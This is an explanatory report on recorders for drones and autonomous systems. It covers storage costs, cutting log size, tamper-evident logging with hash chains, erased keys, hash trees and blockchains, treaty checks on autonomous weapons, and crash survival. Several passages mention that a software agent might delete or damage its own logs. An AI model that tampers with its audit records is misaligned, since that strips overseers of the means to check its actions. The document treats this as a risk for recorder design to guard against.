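Components are often a small part of a recorder's cost, because someone also has to connect it, write its software and prove that it does not disturb the flight. If that work cost $200,000, it would add $2,000 to each aircraft in a series of 100 but only $20 in a series of 10,000. Some of the work recurs. Ellipsis, for example, must first learn the autopilot's normal behaviour, so engineers may have to repeat the learning stage after a software update.

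Storing and reading the logs costs money for as long as the fleet flies. A company with 100 drones, each making ten 20-minute flights a day, would collect 10 MB of decision records a day, or 750 GB of compressed video. Watching the video would take 333 hours for each day of flying. The plain variables alone come to six million numbers per flight, too many to read without software.

Silalahi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) propose DroPTC, a system that automatically finds and classifies problems in drone flight logs. They point out that one log message may contain several sentences, so flagging the whole message does not show which part indicates the fault. A designer can avoid some of this work by giving each kind of event its own code, since a computer can sort codes far more reliably than sentences.

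### What the parts cost in late 2026

Memory was one of the cheapest parts of a recorder until the AI industry's demand for chips pushed up its price. Tom's Hardware's *Memory cards and flash drives prices rocket 124%* compares the lowest Amazon prices of 2025 with those of April 2026 and finds a median rise of about 124% across cards and USB drives. Prices of small cards rose less. A 64 GB SanDisk Extreme microSD card went from $11.27 to $15.41, while the 128 GB version went from $15.99 to $37.99 and the 512 GB version from $36.99 to $104.50. By 29 November 2026, Horne was recommending the 512 GB card as a bargain at $119.99, which was below its usual price of about $139.99 but more than three times its 2025 low.

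The simpler kinds of flash memory, which manufacturers often solder onto circuit boards, have been scarce too. In July, *Niche demand drives SLC NAND prices up nearly tenfold* (Han, 2026) reported on one durable type. Two months later, *NOR Flash and SLC NAND production are under threat* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described chipmakers moving capacity to more profitable products. This shortage may affect makers of cheap autopilot boards more than the price of memory cards does, because a board with no card slot needs a memory chip.

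The worst of the rise in flash memory prices may be over. In October, the market researcher TrendForce still expected contract prices to rise by 15–20% in the last quarter of the year, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). By 19 November, prices for immediate delivery had fallen by about 20% in two weeks, according to TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026). TrendForce now expects contract prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2027 because Chinese cloud companies are cutting their orders, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). TechSpot's report of the forecast gives the second quarter instead.

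The next table compares these prices with the vehicle prices given earlier, and adds a hypothetical $500 drone because the cheapest machines are the hardest case. Two of the component prices are assumptions: $2 for a secure chip, which holds a secret key and signs records with it, and the $4,000 used earlier for a crash-protected recorder.

| Component | Hypothetical $500 drone | Skydio X2D, $39,800 | Switchblade 600, $100,000 | Ghost Bat, $2 million |
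|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure chip, $2 (assumed) | 0.4% | 0.005% | 0.002% | 0.0001% |
| 64 GB card, $15.41 (April 2026) | 3.1% | 0.04% | 0.015% | 0.0008% |
| 512 GB card, $119.99 (November 2026) | 24% | 0.3% | 0.12% | 0.006% |
| Crash-protected recorder, $4,000 (assumed) | 800% | 10% | 4% | 0.2% |

The 64 GB card has probably become more expensive since April, but even at $21 it would cost only about 4% of the price of the $500 drone. It could hold the 100 variables from more than 2,600 flights, or compressed video from 85. The memory shortage has therefore made it expensive to store video on very cheap drones, but has barely changed the cost of storing records of decisions.

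Only the protected recorder could be too expensive for the two mid-priced drones, even if the assumed price of the chip is off by a few dollars. On large aircraft, even the recorder adds little to the price. The US bill that Milonas and colleagues describe would cap the price of attritable drones that accompany crewed aircraft at $10 million each, and the recorder would add 0.04% to that. The requirements for expendable platforms have to settle whether a drone's low price should excuse its maker from recording at all.

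### Recording less

Engineers have several ways to shrink a log, and each throws away something that an investigator might need.

The simplest way to shrink a log is to record a value only when it changes. A flight mode that changes four times in 20 minutes needs four entries, compared with 60,000 at 50 readings a second. For values that fluctuate constantly, the designer sets a threshold. Huang and colleagues found that motor outputs in steady flight typically varied by less than 0.01, and their system ignores changes smaller than that. The log then omits small variations, which might have included the first sign of a failing motor.

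A logger that saves a reading only when it changes by more than a set threshold should compare each reading with the last one it saved. If it compares each reading with the one just before it, it can miss a slow drift, because no single step crosses the threshold. The logger should also write a brief "still running" entry every few seconds, so that a quiet period does not look like a gap in the log.

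Ellipsis applies the same principle to whole sequences of actions. It discards the exact time of each routine request and the precise order of events across concurrent tasks. Bansal and colleagues tested it against an intruder program that overwrote each of the autopilot's motor commands immediately after it was issued. The log recorded the intruder's actions in full, so the attack was obvious. But it gave only a range of times for the autopilot's own requests, so in a less clear case an investigator might not be able to tell which of two programs acted first.

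A recorder can also record less often when little is happening. If the drone saves its 100 variables 50 times a second during five 30-second periods around important events, and once a second for the rest of the flight, the log shrinks from 24 MB to 3.4 MB. As in triggered recording, a buffer has to hold the most recent full-rate data. Outside the five periods, one reading a second cannot capture rapid changes, such as a vibration that repeats several times a second, even if the vibration builds up for ten minutes and eventually breaks a propeller.

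Images offer the largest savings. A drone could store a list of detected objects instead of the picture. Recording 20 objects at 32 bytes each, ten times a second, would take 7.7 MB over the flight, about 1% of the compressed video. However, this discards everything the software failed to detect, which may be what is under investigation. Saving one still image with each decision would recover much of the lost information. At 200 kB each, 50 stills would take 10 MB. Together with the decision records, the object lists and the variables at two rates, the whole flight would need about 21 MB, which is slightly too much for a 16 MB onboard chip but would fit easily on any memory card.

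Stronger compression keeps every image but reduces its quality. Yao and Atkins (2019), in *The Smart Black Box*, ran object-detection software on road images at four levels of JPEG compression. The software no longer reproduced its original results on heavily compressed images, although a person could still make out the scene. An investigator might therefore see a pedestrian in the saved video but be unable to test whether the car's software had detected her, because the software could give a different result on the degraded images. Yao and Atkins mention an earlier road study that recorded nearly 64,400 hours of driving and kept 17 TB of compressed video. People could use such recordings to look for the causes of events, but the quality was too poor for automatic scene recognition.

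Their proposed smart black box decides what data to keep by estimating its value. They put the raw output of a self-driving car's sensors at up to 1 GB a second. At that rate, 512 GB of storage fills in eight and a half minutes, and a recorder that always overwrites its oldest data would lose a near miss soon after it happened. The smart black box gives each moment a value between 0 and 1. Ordinary driving scores low, while a crash, hard braking or another car cutting in scores higher, with rarer events worth more. The recorder groups neighbouring moments, compresses the less valuable ones more heavily and, when the storage is full, deletes the group with the lowest value, whatever its age.

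Yao and Atkins tested this in simulated motorway traffic, where the recorder knew the position and speed of every nearby car. On a real road, it would have the same weakness as a trigger that relies on the machine's own perception, because events the machine failed to detect would be among the first discarded. A later version, *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021), bases the value on how abnormal the video looks, which should catch some events not on a fixed list. For the garden drone, it would make sense to also value uncertainty highly, so that a record of an object scored 0.44 "animal" and 0.38 "person" would be worth keeping even if nothing had visibly gone wrong.

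Even a perfect scoring method would discard most records of ordinary operation, and some complaints are about ordinary operation. If residents said that a company's drones routinely flew too low over a school, the evidence would be in the records of hundreds of uneventful flights, which the recorder would have scored as not worth keeping.

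## Making a record that shows tampering

Other people have to decide whether to believe a drone's record. In the garden accident, the company that flew the drone would give the injured person's lawyer the "person" score of 0.38 and the low battery reading.

Several parties could have a reason to change the records. The operator might raise the recorded battery level to hide that it sent the drone out with too little charge. The maker might lower the score to 0.08 so that the cause looks like a poor view of the lawn rather than a badly chosen threshold. White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019), who designed a recorder for robots in *Black Block Recorder*, worry about collusion between a robot and its maker after an accident, and about strangers who get hold of an unsupervised robot. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), observe that experienced intruders often attack the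 logging system first, to remove their traces or frame someone else. The autonomous software is also a risk, even without a motive, because a software agent told to free up disk space might delete its own logs.

A record is tamper-evident if later changes to it can be detected, even if nothing prevents them. How well a method works depends largely on when the forger gains control. An intruder usually gets in after the drone has written some entries, but the operator and the maker have had access from the start.

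### Chaining the entries together

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short code that a public formula computes from data of any length. One common formula, SHA-256, always produces 32 bytes. A tiny change to the data produces an unrelated code. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. An investigator who has only the hash of a video can therefore check whether a copy that turns up a year later is identical to the original.

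In a hash chain, the recorder computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash formula, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries from the garden drone, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Hash in the log | Hash after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:32:05 Height 8 m, descending | 7a1c | 7a1c |
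| 2 | 14:32:07 Person 0.38, continue descent | e09b | 5f20 |
| 3 | 14:32:11 Unexplained jolt at 2 m | 41d6 | c873 |

Suppose someone changes 0.38 to 0.08. An investigator who recomputes the chain gets 5f20 for entry 2, where the log has e09b. If the forger has also replaced e09b, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because 41d6 was computed from the old hash. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every hash from the edited entry to the end of the log.

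A computer can do that in a moment, since the formula contains no secret. So a chain is only useful if someone beyond the forger's reach holds one of the later hashes. If the drone had sent 41d6 to the insurer right after the jolt, nobody could construct a different history ending in 41d6.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash chain of 10,000 simulated events from a software agent by editing an event at each of ten positions. Checking the chain revealed nine of the edits. It missed the edit to the last event because there was no later hash to check it against. A forger who also recomputed the later hashes would have gone undetected at all ten positions.

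### Keys that the recorder erases

A secret key can stop a forger from recomputing the chain. In the method that Schneier and Kelsey published in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), the recorder uses a key to compute an authentication code for each hash in the chain. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code. A permanent key would not be enough, because an intruder who broke into the drone would find it. The recorder therefore derives a new key after every entry and erases the old one:

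kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

A trusted computer elsewhere holds a copy of the first key, from which it can derive all the others. If an intruder takes over the drone just after entry 3, they find k₄ and can write valid entries from then on. But changing entry 2 undetected requires k₂, and nobody can run the hash formula backwards to get it. If the intruder takes over before the recorder has erased k₃, they can also change entry 3 undetected.

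This protects older entries from someone who gains access later, but not from someone who has known the first key from the start, so neither the operator nor the maker should have that key. An insurer or a regulator could issue it, but the operator might still copy it from the drone's memory before take-off unless the hardware prevents this.

Schneier and Kelsey say that their method cannot prevent deletion or protect entries that the machine writes after an attacker has taken over. It reveals a deletion only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted computer. They add that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection should simply send its entries away as it writes them. In an email that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey says that such logs work only if the machine is "honest when the logs are written".

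Whoever checks the log also has to check the code on every entry. Schneier and Kelsey treated a valid code on the last hash as proof that all the earlier entries were intact, but Ma and Tsudik found that this fails after a break-in. An intruder who holds the current key can edit old entries, recompute the hash chain and put a valid code on the last hash. The codes beside the old entries will no longer match, but someone who checks only the last code won't notice.

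Ma and Tsudik estimate that the method adds at least 64 bytes to each entry, half for the hash and half for the code. They consider that impractical for sensors and medical implants. The garden drone writes 50 decision records per flight, so the method would add at least 3.2 kB.

Speed is a problem on busier computers. Many logging systems queue entries and protect them a little later, so a fast intruder can alter them in the meantime. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) present Nitro, a logging system that computes the code as soon as an entry exists. In their tests, other logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of their data under heavy load, while Nitro lost almost none. They ran it on a machine with 36 processor cores, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a drone's small computer. A drone that logs a few decisions a minute would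 not come near such loads, but one that logs every request to its operating system might.

### Proving one entry without handing over the rest

A chain is inefficient when an investigator needs to check only one entry. To prove that an entry belongs to a chain of a million, the operator has to supply data on every entry after it.

A hash tree avoids this. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. Suppose there are eight entries and an investigator wants proof that entry 3 is among them. The operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The investigator combines these with the hash of entry 3 and checks that the result equals the root.

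Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for one entry in a million needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach tested the method on a log of 80 million events in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). A complete proof for any event took up about 3 kB, whereas a chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB.

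A root covers the log at only one moment, so an operator could publish a valid root every evening and change the previous day's entries each time. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the operator prove, again with a short list of hashes, that the log under a new root still contains every entry under an older one, unchanged. The operator cannot produce this proof if any of those entries have been altered.

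An investigator can also use the tree to check that a set of search results is complete. Suppose each branch stores the highest "person" score among the entries below it, and the hashes cover these scores too. An investigator who asks for every entry with a score above 0.30 can then confirm that the operator omitted only branches whose highest score was 0.30 or lower. Crosby and Wallach give the example of a bank that must produce all transactions above a certain sum.

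A tree takes more work to extend than a chain. Crosby and Wallach's program handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing. White and colleagues chose a chain for their robots because adding an entry takes the same amount of work however long the log becomes, and investigators' computers can do the slower work of checking it. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain every event and also build a small tree for each batch of 100.

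A hash does not hide an entry that can be guessed. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so anyone who knows the rest of the entry can hash all 101 versions and see which one matches. A recorder that has to keep neighbouring entries secret should add a random number to each one before hashing it.

### When someone cuts off the end

If someone deletes entry 3 from the garden drone's log, entries 1 and 2 still form an unbroken chain with valid authentication codes. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. An intruder can use it to remove the newest entries, which record the break-in. An operator could also use it after a crash. A falling drone may lose power at any moment, so investigators expect its log to stop early and may not ask whether later entries were deleted.

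Schneier and Kelsey's recorder writes a special closing entry and then erases its last key. A missing closing entry is a warning sign on an office computer, but a drone may crash before it can write one. To address this, Ma and Tsudik merge all the authentication codes into one running code and erase the separate ones. A forger who deletes entries from the end of the log then cannot remove their contribution from the merged code. However, *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) reports that a later researcher broke two variants of the underlying technique, recovering secret keys and forging logs.

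Nitro also keeps a merged code in working memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy with the log. Zhao and colleagues encrypt the copies because a forger could otherwise restore an old one and delete every log entry made after it. But if a drone lost power, the code in working memory would be lost, and investigators would have only the older saved copies.

A vehicle that may crash can better protect its log by sending summaries to an outside party during the journey. The latest hash of a chain, or the root of a tree, covers every earlier entry in 32 bytes. The drone should add a digital signature of, say, 64 bytes, which only its private key can produce but anyone can check. One signed summary a minute would come to 1.9 kB over a 20-minute flight, or 1.5 seconds of radio time at 10 kilobits a second. After the flight, nobody could alter or remove any entry made before the last summary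 without contradicting it.

Up to a minute of entries would remain unprotected, and in an accident those would probably be the most important ones. Sending a summary every second would take about 92 seconds of radio time. It is simpler to send the decision records themselves, since all 50 take only 8 seconds. Summaries are more useful for video and other data that is too large to transmit.

Outside summaries also expose an operator who shows different logs to different people, even when each log is internally consistent. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forked logs. Neither the chain nor the tree exposed any of them, but comparing the logs with summaries the recorder had already stored outside exposed all ten. Somebody has to make the comparison, because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, a log keeper who knows that nobody will check a particular summary can freely change the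 entries it covers.

Vehicles without an outside connection can help verify one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that exchange their latest hashes, with each recording the other's hash in its own log. If drones from two delivery companies did this whenever they met, neither company could rewrite earlier entries undetected without the other's help. If both drones belonged to the same company, the exchange would still protect against an intruder, but the company could rewrite both logs.

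### Storage that the software cannot reach

Keeping a key from the operator, or a log from the software it describes, requires hardware. The cheapest option is a secure chip, like the $2 one in the earlier price comparison, which signs records with a key the autopilot cannot read.

A stronger design runs the logging program itself in a protected area of the main processor. Shepherd and colleagues built one, called EmLog, on an ordinary development board with an ARM processor, the type found in many small devices. EmLog used about 1 MB of working memory and protected 430 to 625 entries a second, which is fast enough for the garden drone's decisions and for 50 rows of flight variables a second. It needed about five times the storage of an unprotected log, so the 24 MB of variables from one flight would grow to about 120 MB.

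EmLog protects log entries once they reach the protected area, but ordinary software creates them, so an intruder who controls that software can submit false ones. Shepherd and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as working out a key from the chip's power use, but an enemy who captures a drone could attempt them.

Write-once storage accepts new data but prevents existing data from being changed or deleted. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues built such a device, Socarrat, from a single-board computer for about €100. It appears to the logging machine as an ordinary USB disk. Microsoft's *HardLog* describes a similar approach for office computers, in which a separate audit device stores the entries. The tested version used an ARM board with 2 GB of memory and a 250 GB disk.

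White and colleagues rejected write-once memory for mass-produced robots as too expensive. A €100 device would add more than a fifth to the price of a $500 drone. Write-once storage protects the record only against commands from the computer, so a thief or a fire can still destroy the device.

A software agent's operator can keep its log on a machine that the agent cannot control. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, recommend this for AI agents that defend computer networks. Such agents can revoke passwords and isolate servers, so they may have the access needed to damage their own records. The researchers want every decision recorded in "a vault the agent cannot rewrite" and, for high-impact uses, a one-way connection that carries data into the vault but no commands. They tested the idea only by reasoning through two imagined incidents.

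### Blockchain recorders

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and extend under agreed rules, so that no single member can rewrite it unnoticed. A recorder can use one in place of the outside party to store the summaries, while the log itself is kept elsewhere.

White and colleagues' recorder links a robot's messages in a chain and stores checkpoints in a shared ledger. Each checkpoint is only 36 bytes, made up of a 32-byte hash and a four-byte entry number. But the smallest message that carries one is 965 bytes, because both the robot and its recorder have to sign it. A forger would therefore have to compromise both to add a false checkpoint.

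A small research robot that logs about 1,000 messages a second would need an estimated 400 kilobits a second to send every checkpoint, or about 110 kilobits a second to send one checkpoint per second for each of its 20 data streams. Even the lower rate is 11 times what a 10-kilobit-per-second link can carry. One 965-byte message a minute would fit easily, since each would take less than a second to send.

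Blockchains are also slow, because several computers have to agree on each addition. In *A Blockchain-based Traceability System for AI-Driven Engine Blade Inspection* (2026), writing a record to the blockchain took 2,087 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.72 milliseconds for an ordinary database on the same hardware. *Event-driven Fabric Blockchain -- ROS 2 Interface* (2023) measured a delay of 350 to 400 milliseconds in each direction when control messages for simulated drones were sent through a blockchain. The garden drone would descend two metres during a two-second wait, so it should act first and the recorder should add the summary to the blockchain afterwards.

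Vehicles can also run the ledger themselves. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), 12 robots each kept a copy and added a block about every ten seconds. The design favours sending only the group's agreed results to a public blockchain.

Public blockchains charge a fee for each addition, and the choice of network affects the cost far more than the size of the log does. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated that recording one summary for every 100 events would cost $6,885 for 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Both figures assume particular fees and exchange rates. At one event a second, up to 100 seconds of entries would be exposed to tampering before each summary was recorded. Recording a summary every ten seconds would raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

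To record a typical event locally, the complete recorder took about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Building and signing the summary at the end of each batch took much longer, about 30 milliseconds. That is 12 cycles on a drone whose control loop runs 400 times a second, so this work should run on a different processor from the flight controls.

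Most operators probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties can agree on one in advance, but they did not test one. A drone company, its insurer and its regulator know one another before any accident and could choose a service together. A public blockchain makes more sense for strangers, such as two companies whose software agents pass tasks to each other. White and colleagues note that even then, the blockchain establishes the order of events but not their exact times.

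### Secret records of attacks

Armed forces will not publish their targeting data, but they could publish hashes of it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggest this as a way to enforce a treaty that would ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own but allow remotely controlled ones. The two kinds may differ only in software, and inspectors have practically no way to prove that a weapon lacks an autonomous setting, so Gubrud and Altmann want to establish after an attack whether a person ordered it.

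Their scheme would work as follows.

1. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The codes could come from physical keys that each of them has to guard.
2. The data from just before the attack up to the order itself becomes the record of the engagement. The state keeps it secret.
3. A device on the console stores the hash of that record and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because everyone may know how it works.
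4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from the treaty body visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes and times.
6. If there is good reason to question an attack, the treaty body asks the state for the record and compares it with the hash.

The state has to commit to one account of each attack before it knows which attacks anyone will question. The recorded times provide a further check, because an order given after the weapon fired cannot have caused the shot.

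Gubrud and Altmann present this as a first sketch, and some details need work. A leak of the treaty body's database would reveal more than the "strings of gibberish" they predict, because the database would also contain the times, from which an enemy could learn when and how often a state had attacked. They also want a state to be able to reveal selected details of an attack, but with a single hash, inspectors need the whole record to check any part of it. If the glass box stored the root of a hash tree instead, the state could reveal the order and the operator's code but keep the sensor images secret.

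A matching hash would prove that the record existed when the glass box sealed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true. A state could feed staged video to the console, or tell its operators to approve every target that the software proposed. The recording would show someone pressing a button, but not whether they had thought about the target. In Du and Chen's system for auditing groups of machines, a false message from someone with a valid key also passes every check, although it remains tied to that key.

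The hashes also would not prove that the set of records was complete. A weapon without a glass box would leave no hash, which is why Gubrud and Altmann want every remotely operated weapon registered and inspected. If a registered weapon fired and its box held no matching entry, inspectors would have grounds for suspicion, but they would first have to work out which weapon had fired. Recording at both the weapon and the console helps, because the state has to falsify two boxes. Du and Chen use a similar check, in which delivery receipts show that a message once existed even if someone later removed it. With a one-way attack drone, though, the explosion would destroy the box on the weapon, and inspectors would have only the one on the console.

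Finally, a hash cannot replace a lost record. If the state refused to hand over the record, or said that a fire had destroyed it, the treaty body could not reconstruct a video from a 32-byte hash. It could prove that a record of the attack had existed, but not what the record contained.

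## When the vehicle is destroyed, lost or captured

A hash can prove that a record existed, but an investigator needs the record itself to learn what the drone did. ASSURE's *Identify Flight Recorder Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration* (2024), a study by US universities for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists 15 common small drones, all of which store their flight data on a microSD card. Most small drones hold the card in an ordinary slot, which doesn't protect it from a crash or fire, and some can fly without a recorder.

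### Impact, fire and water

An airliner's recorder keeps its memory in an armoured module. Curtiss-Wright's *Anatomy of a Flight Recorder* (2023), a recorder maker's guide, calls this module the hardest part to make and qualify. Two European standards set the survival tests, ED-112 for full-size recorders and ED-155 for lighter ones on small aircraft. The table compares these tests with the ratings of two common brands of microSD card. The figures come from ASSURE, except the 1,100°C temperature of the intense fire test, which comes from L3Harris' *SRVIVR25* (2022), a datasheet for an airliner recorder.

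| Test | Full recorder (ED-112) | Lightweight recorder (ED-155) | MicroSD card ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds | 1,000 g for about 5 milliseconds | 1,500 g for 0.5 milliseconds |
| Piercing | 227 kg dropped 3 m, with a 6 mm contact point | None | None |
| Crushing | 2,270 kg for 5 minutes | 463 kg for 5 minutes | None |
| Intense fire | 1,100°C for 60 minutes | Same heat for 15 minutes | None |
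| Slow fire | 260°C for 10 hours | None | Up to 85°C |
| Water | Pressure at 6,100 m for 30 days | None | 1 m deep for 72 hours |

The card has a higher impact rating than the lightweight recorder (1,500 g versus 1,000 g, where one g is the acceleration due to gravity), but its test lasts only a tenth as long. If the force rises and falls in the same smooth curve in each test, the full recorder's test is like a sudden stop from about 500 km/h, the lightweight recorder's from about 110 km/h and the card's from about 17 km/h.

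An SD card may survive much harsher conditions than it is rated for. Manufacturers publish these ratings voluntarily as a sign of quality. ASSURE's researchers crushed, heated and pierced cards from two makers. They recommend accepting SD cards as data storage for smaller drones, but call for more research on extreme conditions.

Weight is the main obstacle to fitting a stronger recorder. Acron Aviation's brochure *xLDR* describes a lightweight recorder that weighs up to 1.1 kg. Seven of the 15 drones on ASSURE's list each weigh less than that. Another recorder, described in ETEP's *D.T.MUX Sentinel ED-155*, weighs about 3.3 kg, although its maker offers it for drones and other aircraft.

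Small drones hit the ground with much less energy than airliners, so they may not need this much armour. UST Media describes a drone developer who found that a Kevlar cover was enough. Defense Advancement's *State-Of-The-Art Flight Control & GNSS-Denied Navigation Technologies for Tactical UAV Platforms* lists a 70-gram recorder whose maker solders the memory card to the circuit board to better resist vibration. This recorder would shorten the 20-minute flight of the 1.5 kg drone in the earlier example by about a minute and a half. In March 2025, EUROCAE, the body that issues both standards, published ED-155A, an updated lightweight standard whose main goal is a light, low-cost recorder (EUROCAE, 2025).

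### Power cuts, explosions and missing wrecks

Data can also be lost when the card survives intact. Loggers usually collect data in working memory, which is erased when the power fails, and write it to the card in batches. A drone that lost its motors six metres up would hit the ground in about 1.1 seconds. If it wrote to its card once a second and the battery came loose on impact, the log might stop just as the fall began. The whole file may be unreadable if the power fails before the logger has updated the card's index.

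ETEP's recorder writes its data continuously, so the last seconds are already in permanent memory, and a capacitor keeps it running through a power cut of up to two seconds. Curtiss-Wright specifies 200 milliseconds for the same kind of protection. Even a small drone could carry such a capacitor. A recorder that drew 3 watts would need 3 joules to run for an extra second, and a capacitor weighing a few grams can store that.

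None of the survival tests in the table includes a warhead exploding beside the recorder. On a one-way attack drone, the explosion will probably destroy the log, and armour thick enough to protect it would add weight that the designer wants to use for the battery or warhead. Investigators therefore depend heavily on weapons that failed to explode. They can learn from a dud how its type works, but any log it contains covers only its own flight, not that of the drone that killed someone.

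Some wrecks are never found. An airliner's recorder has a beacon that emits a sound signal for 90 days after contact with water, but few owners would send a search vessel to look for a $500 drone. Other aircraft carry deployable recorders, which separate from the aircraft and float. According to ASSURE, deployable recorders face easier tests under the full standard, such as 20 minutes of intense fire instead of 60.

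The FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), written by a committee drawn largely from industry, recommends permitting deployable recorders if they have a safeguard against accidental deployment. It also recommends letting operators meet a recorder requirement by subscribing to a secure cloud service that stores flight data during the flight. Data sent before an aircraft is lost can then be recovered without searching for the wreckage.

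### Records kept off the vehicle

A drone's operator can keep records in several places besides the drone. The data each place receives depends on whether the drone's radio works. An enemy may jam an attack drone's radio, or the designer may have left it out.

| Where the record is | What it captures | If an enemy jams the radio | If the drone has no radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher or control station | Orders sent, telemetry and video received, who was on duty | Orders sent, but nothing from the drone after contact ends | Launch time, place and crew |
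| Relay that passes signals on | Messages in both directions, with times | Messages until the jamming starts | Nothing |
| Another vehicle nearby | Video of the drone's movements and of any strike | The same, if it stores the video on board | The same |
| Mission file saved before launch | Software, settings, maps, permitted targets, approvals | The same | The same |

The control station is the easiest place to start, because it already exists and the operator normally recovers it. ASSURE suggests storing voice and radio data there when a drone has a remote pilot and nobody on board. For autonomous drones, it recommends recording the communication at both ends, since a message sent from one end may never reach the other. Suppose the supervisor of the garden drone pressed "stop" two seconds before the collision. The station's log would prove that the supervisor tried to intervene, but only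 the drone's log could show whether the software ignored the order or never received it.

A relay's log can answer part of that question because it shows how far the order travelled. Even if the relay can't decrypt the messages, it can record their times and sizes. But it can't record anything the drone didn't send, such as the options its software rejected.

When the link is poor, a drone can store its records and send them later. The recorder that UST Media describes keeps data on board when the drone is too far from its station for a good connection. This works for an attritable platform that comes home, but an expendable one usually flies away from its operators until it hits something, so contact may never return. At a symposium on electronic warfare, Steven Fino asked what the military should do if it loses an attritable drone and has no link: "how do I get that information off that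 little buddy?" He added, according to Popular Science's *The Navy doesn’t know what to do with all its drone data*, that otherwise somebody has to fly the mission again. Armed forces therefore have their own reason to retrieve the data, although they may care more about images of the enemy than about decision records.

Some designers leave out the radio so that an enemy cannot jam the link or locate the drone by its transmissions. Others replace it with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. The cable can carry full video back to the control station until impact, so a fibre-optic drone can leave a much better record than a jammed radio drone. But the cable also keeps the drone connected to its station, and autonomous weapons are meant to work without that connection.

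For a silent drone, the mission file may be the only record certain to survive, because it never leaves the base. It also costs almost nothing. Suppose the file permitted attacks on military trucks inside a two-kilometre square, and the drone hit a bus. The file would show which officer approved the square and which recognition model the crew loaded, but not whether the software mistook the bus for a truck or aimed at a real truck and missed. The armed force could also rewrite the file undetected after the attack, unless it had given a hash of it to someone outside the force before launch.

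A second vehicle can film what happened, but the footage does not show how the first drone made its decisions. Drones flying in a group could also exchange copies of their decision records over a short-range link, so that one drone's record can survive on another. If all of them are one-way weapons on the same mission, the copies will probably be destroyed within minutes of the originals.

### Ukraine's strike videos

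Ukraine's drone units routinely store records of their strikes outside the drone. Under a government scheme that began in 2024, units upload video of their attacks to a military system. Reviewers check the footage and award points based on the target, and the units exchange the points for new drones and other equipment. Video of a piloted drone's attack usually comes from the drone's own camera, and the control station saves it as it arrives. The picture cuts out at impact or just before, so crews often add footage from a reconnaissance drone overhead.

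This arrangement deals with several of the problems that make expendable drones hard to audit. The record survives the explosion and includes the unit, time and place, and somebody outside the unit examines it soon after. The arrangement also costs very little, because the crew needs the video to fly the drone anyway.

But the government designed the scheme to confirm successes, so a crew has reason to upload video of a destroyed tank but not of a strike on a family car. An investigator could compare the number of drones issued to a unit with the number of videos uploaded, but jamming brings down so many drones that a missing video would rarely look suspicious. A video also doesn't show what intelligence the crew had about the building they struck.

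The method works less well as drones become more autonomous. If software picks the target after the link is lost, the crew has no video of the final approach. A reconnaissance drone may still film the explosion, but that footage would not show what the attacking drone's software had recognised.

### What an enemy learns from a captured drone

A log that is more useful to an investigator may also be more useful to an enemy who finds it. Many drones start logging when the crew arms the motors, so the first position in the log may be the launch site, and the crew may still be nearby. The route shows how the planners avoided air defences. An enemy who recovers the targeting software can test which disguises fool it. Popular Science describes the risk that an enemy could extract data from a drone it shoots down at sea. It compares this with Ukraine's capture of intact Russian equipment, which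 engineers can take apart to design countermeasures.

Encryption can hide the log from the enemy without destroying it. Before launch, the owner creates a public key, which can only encrypt data, and a private key, which decrypts it. The drone carries the public key, and the private key stays at headquarters. During the flight, the drone encrypts each block of its log with its own temporary key, encrypts that temporary key with the public key, and erases the unencrypted copy of the key. Someone who captured the drone and read every chip on it would recover at most the block it was writing when it crashed.

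This means that if such a drone kills civilians and comes down in the country it attacked, neither country can read the log alone. Investigators there have the memory card, and the attacking state has the private key. An international court could ask for both, but the attacking state could refuse or say that it had lost the key. If every flight had its own pair of keys, the state could release the key for one flight without exposing the logs of the others.

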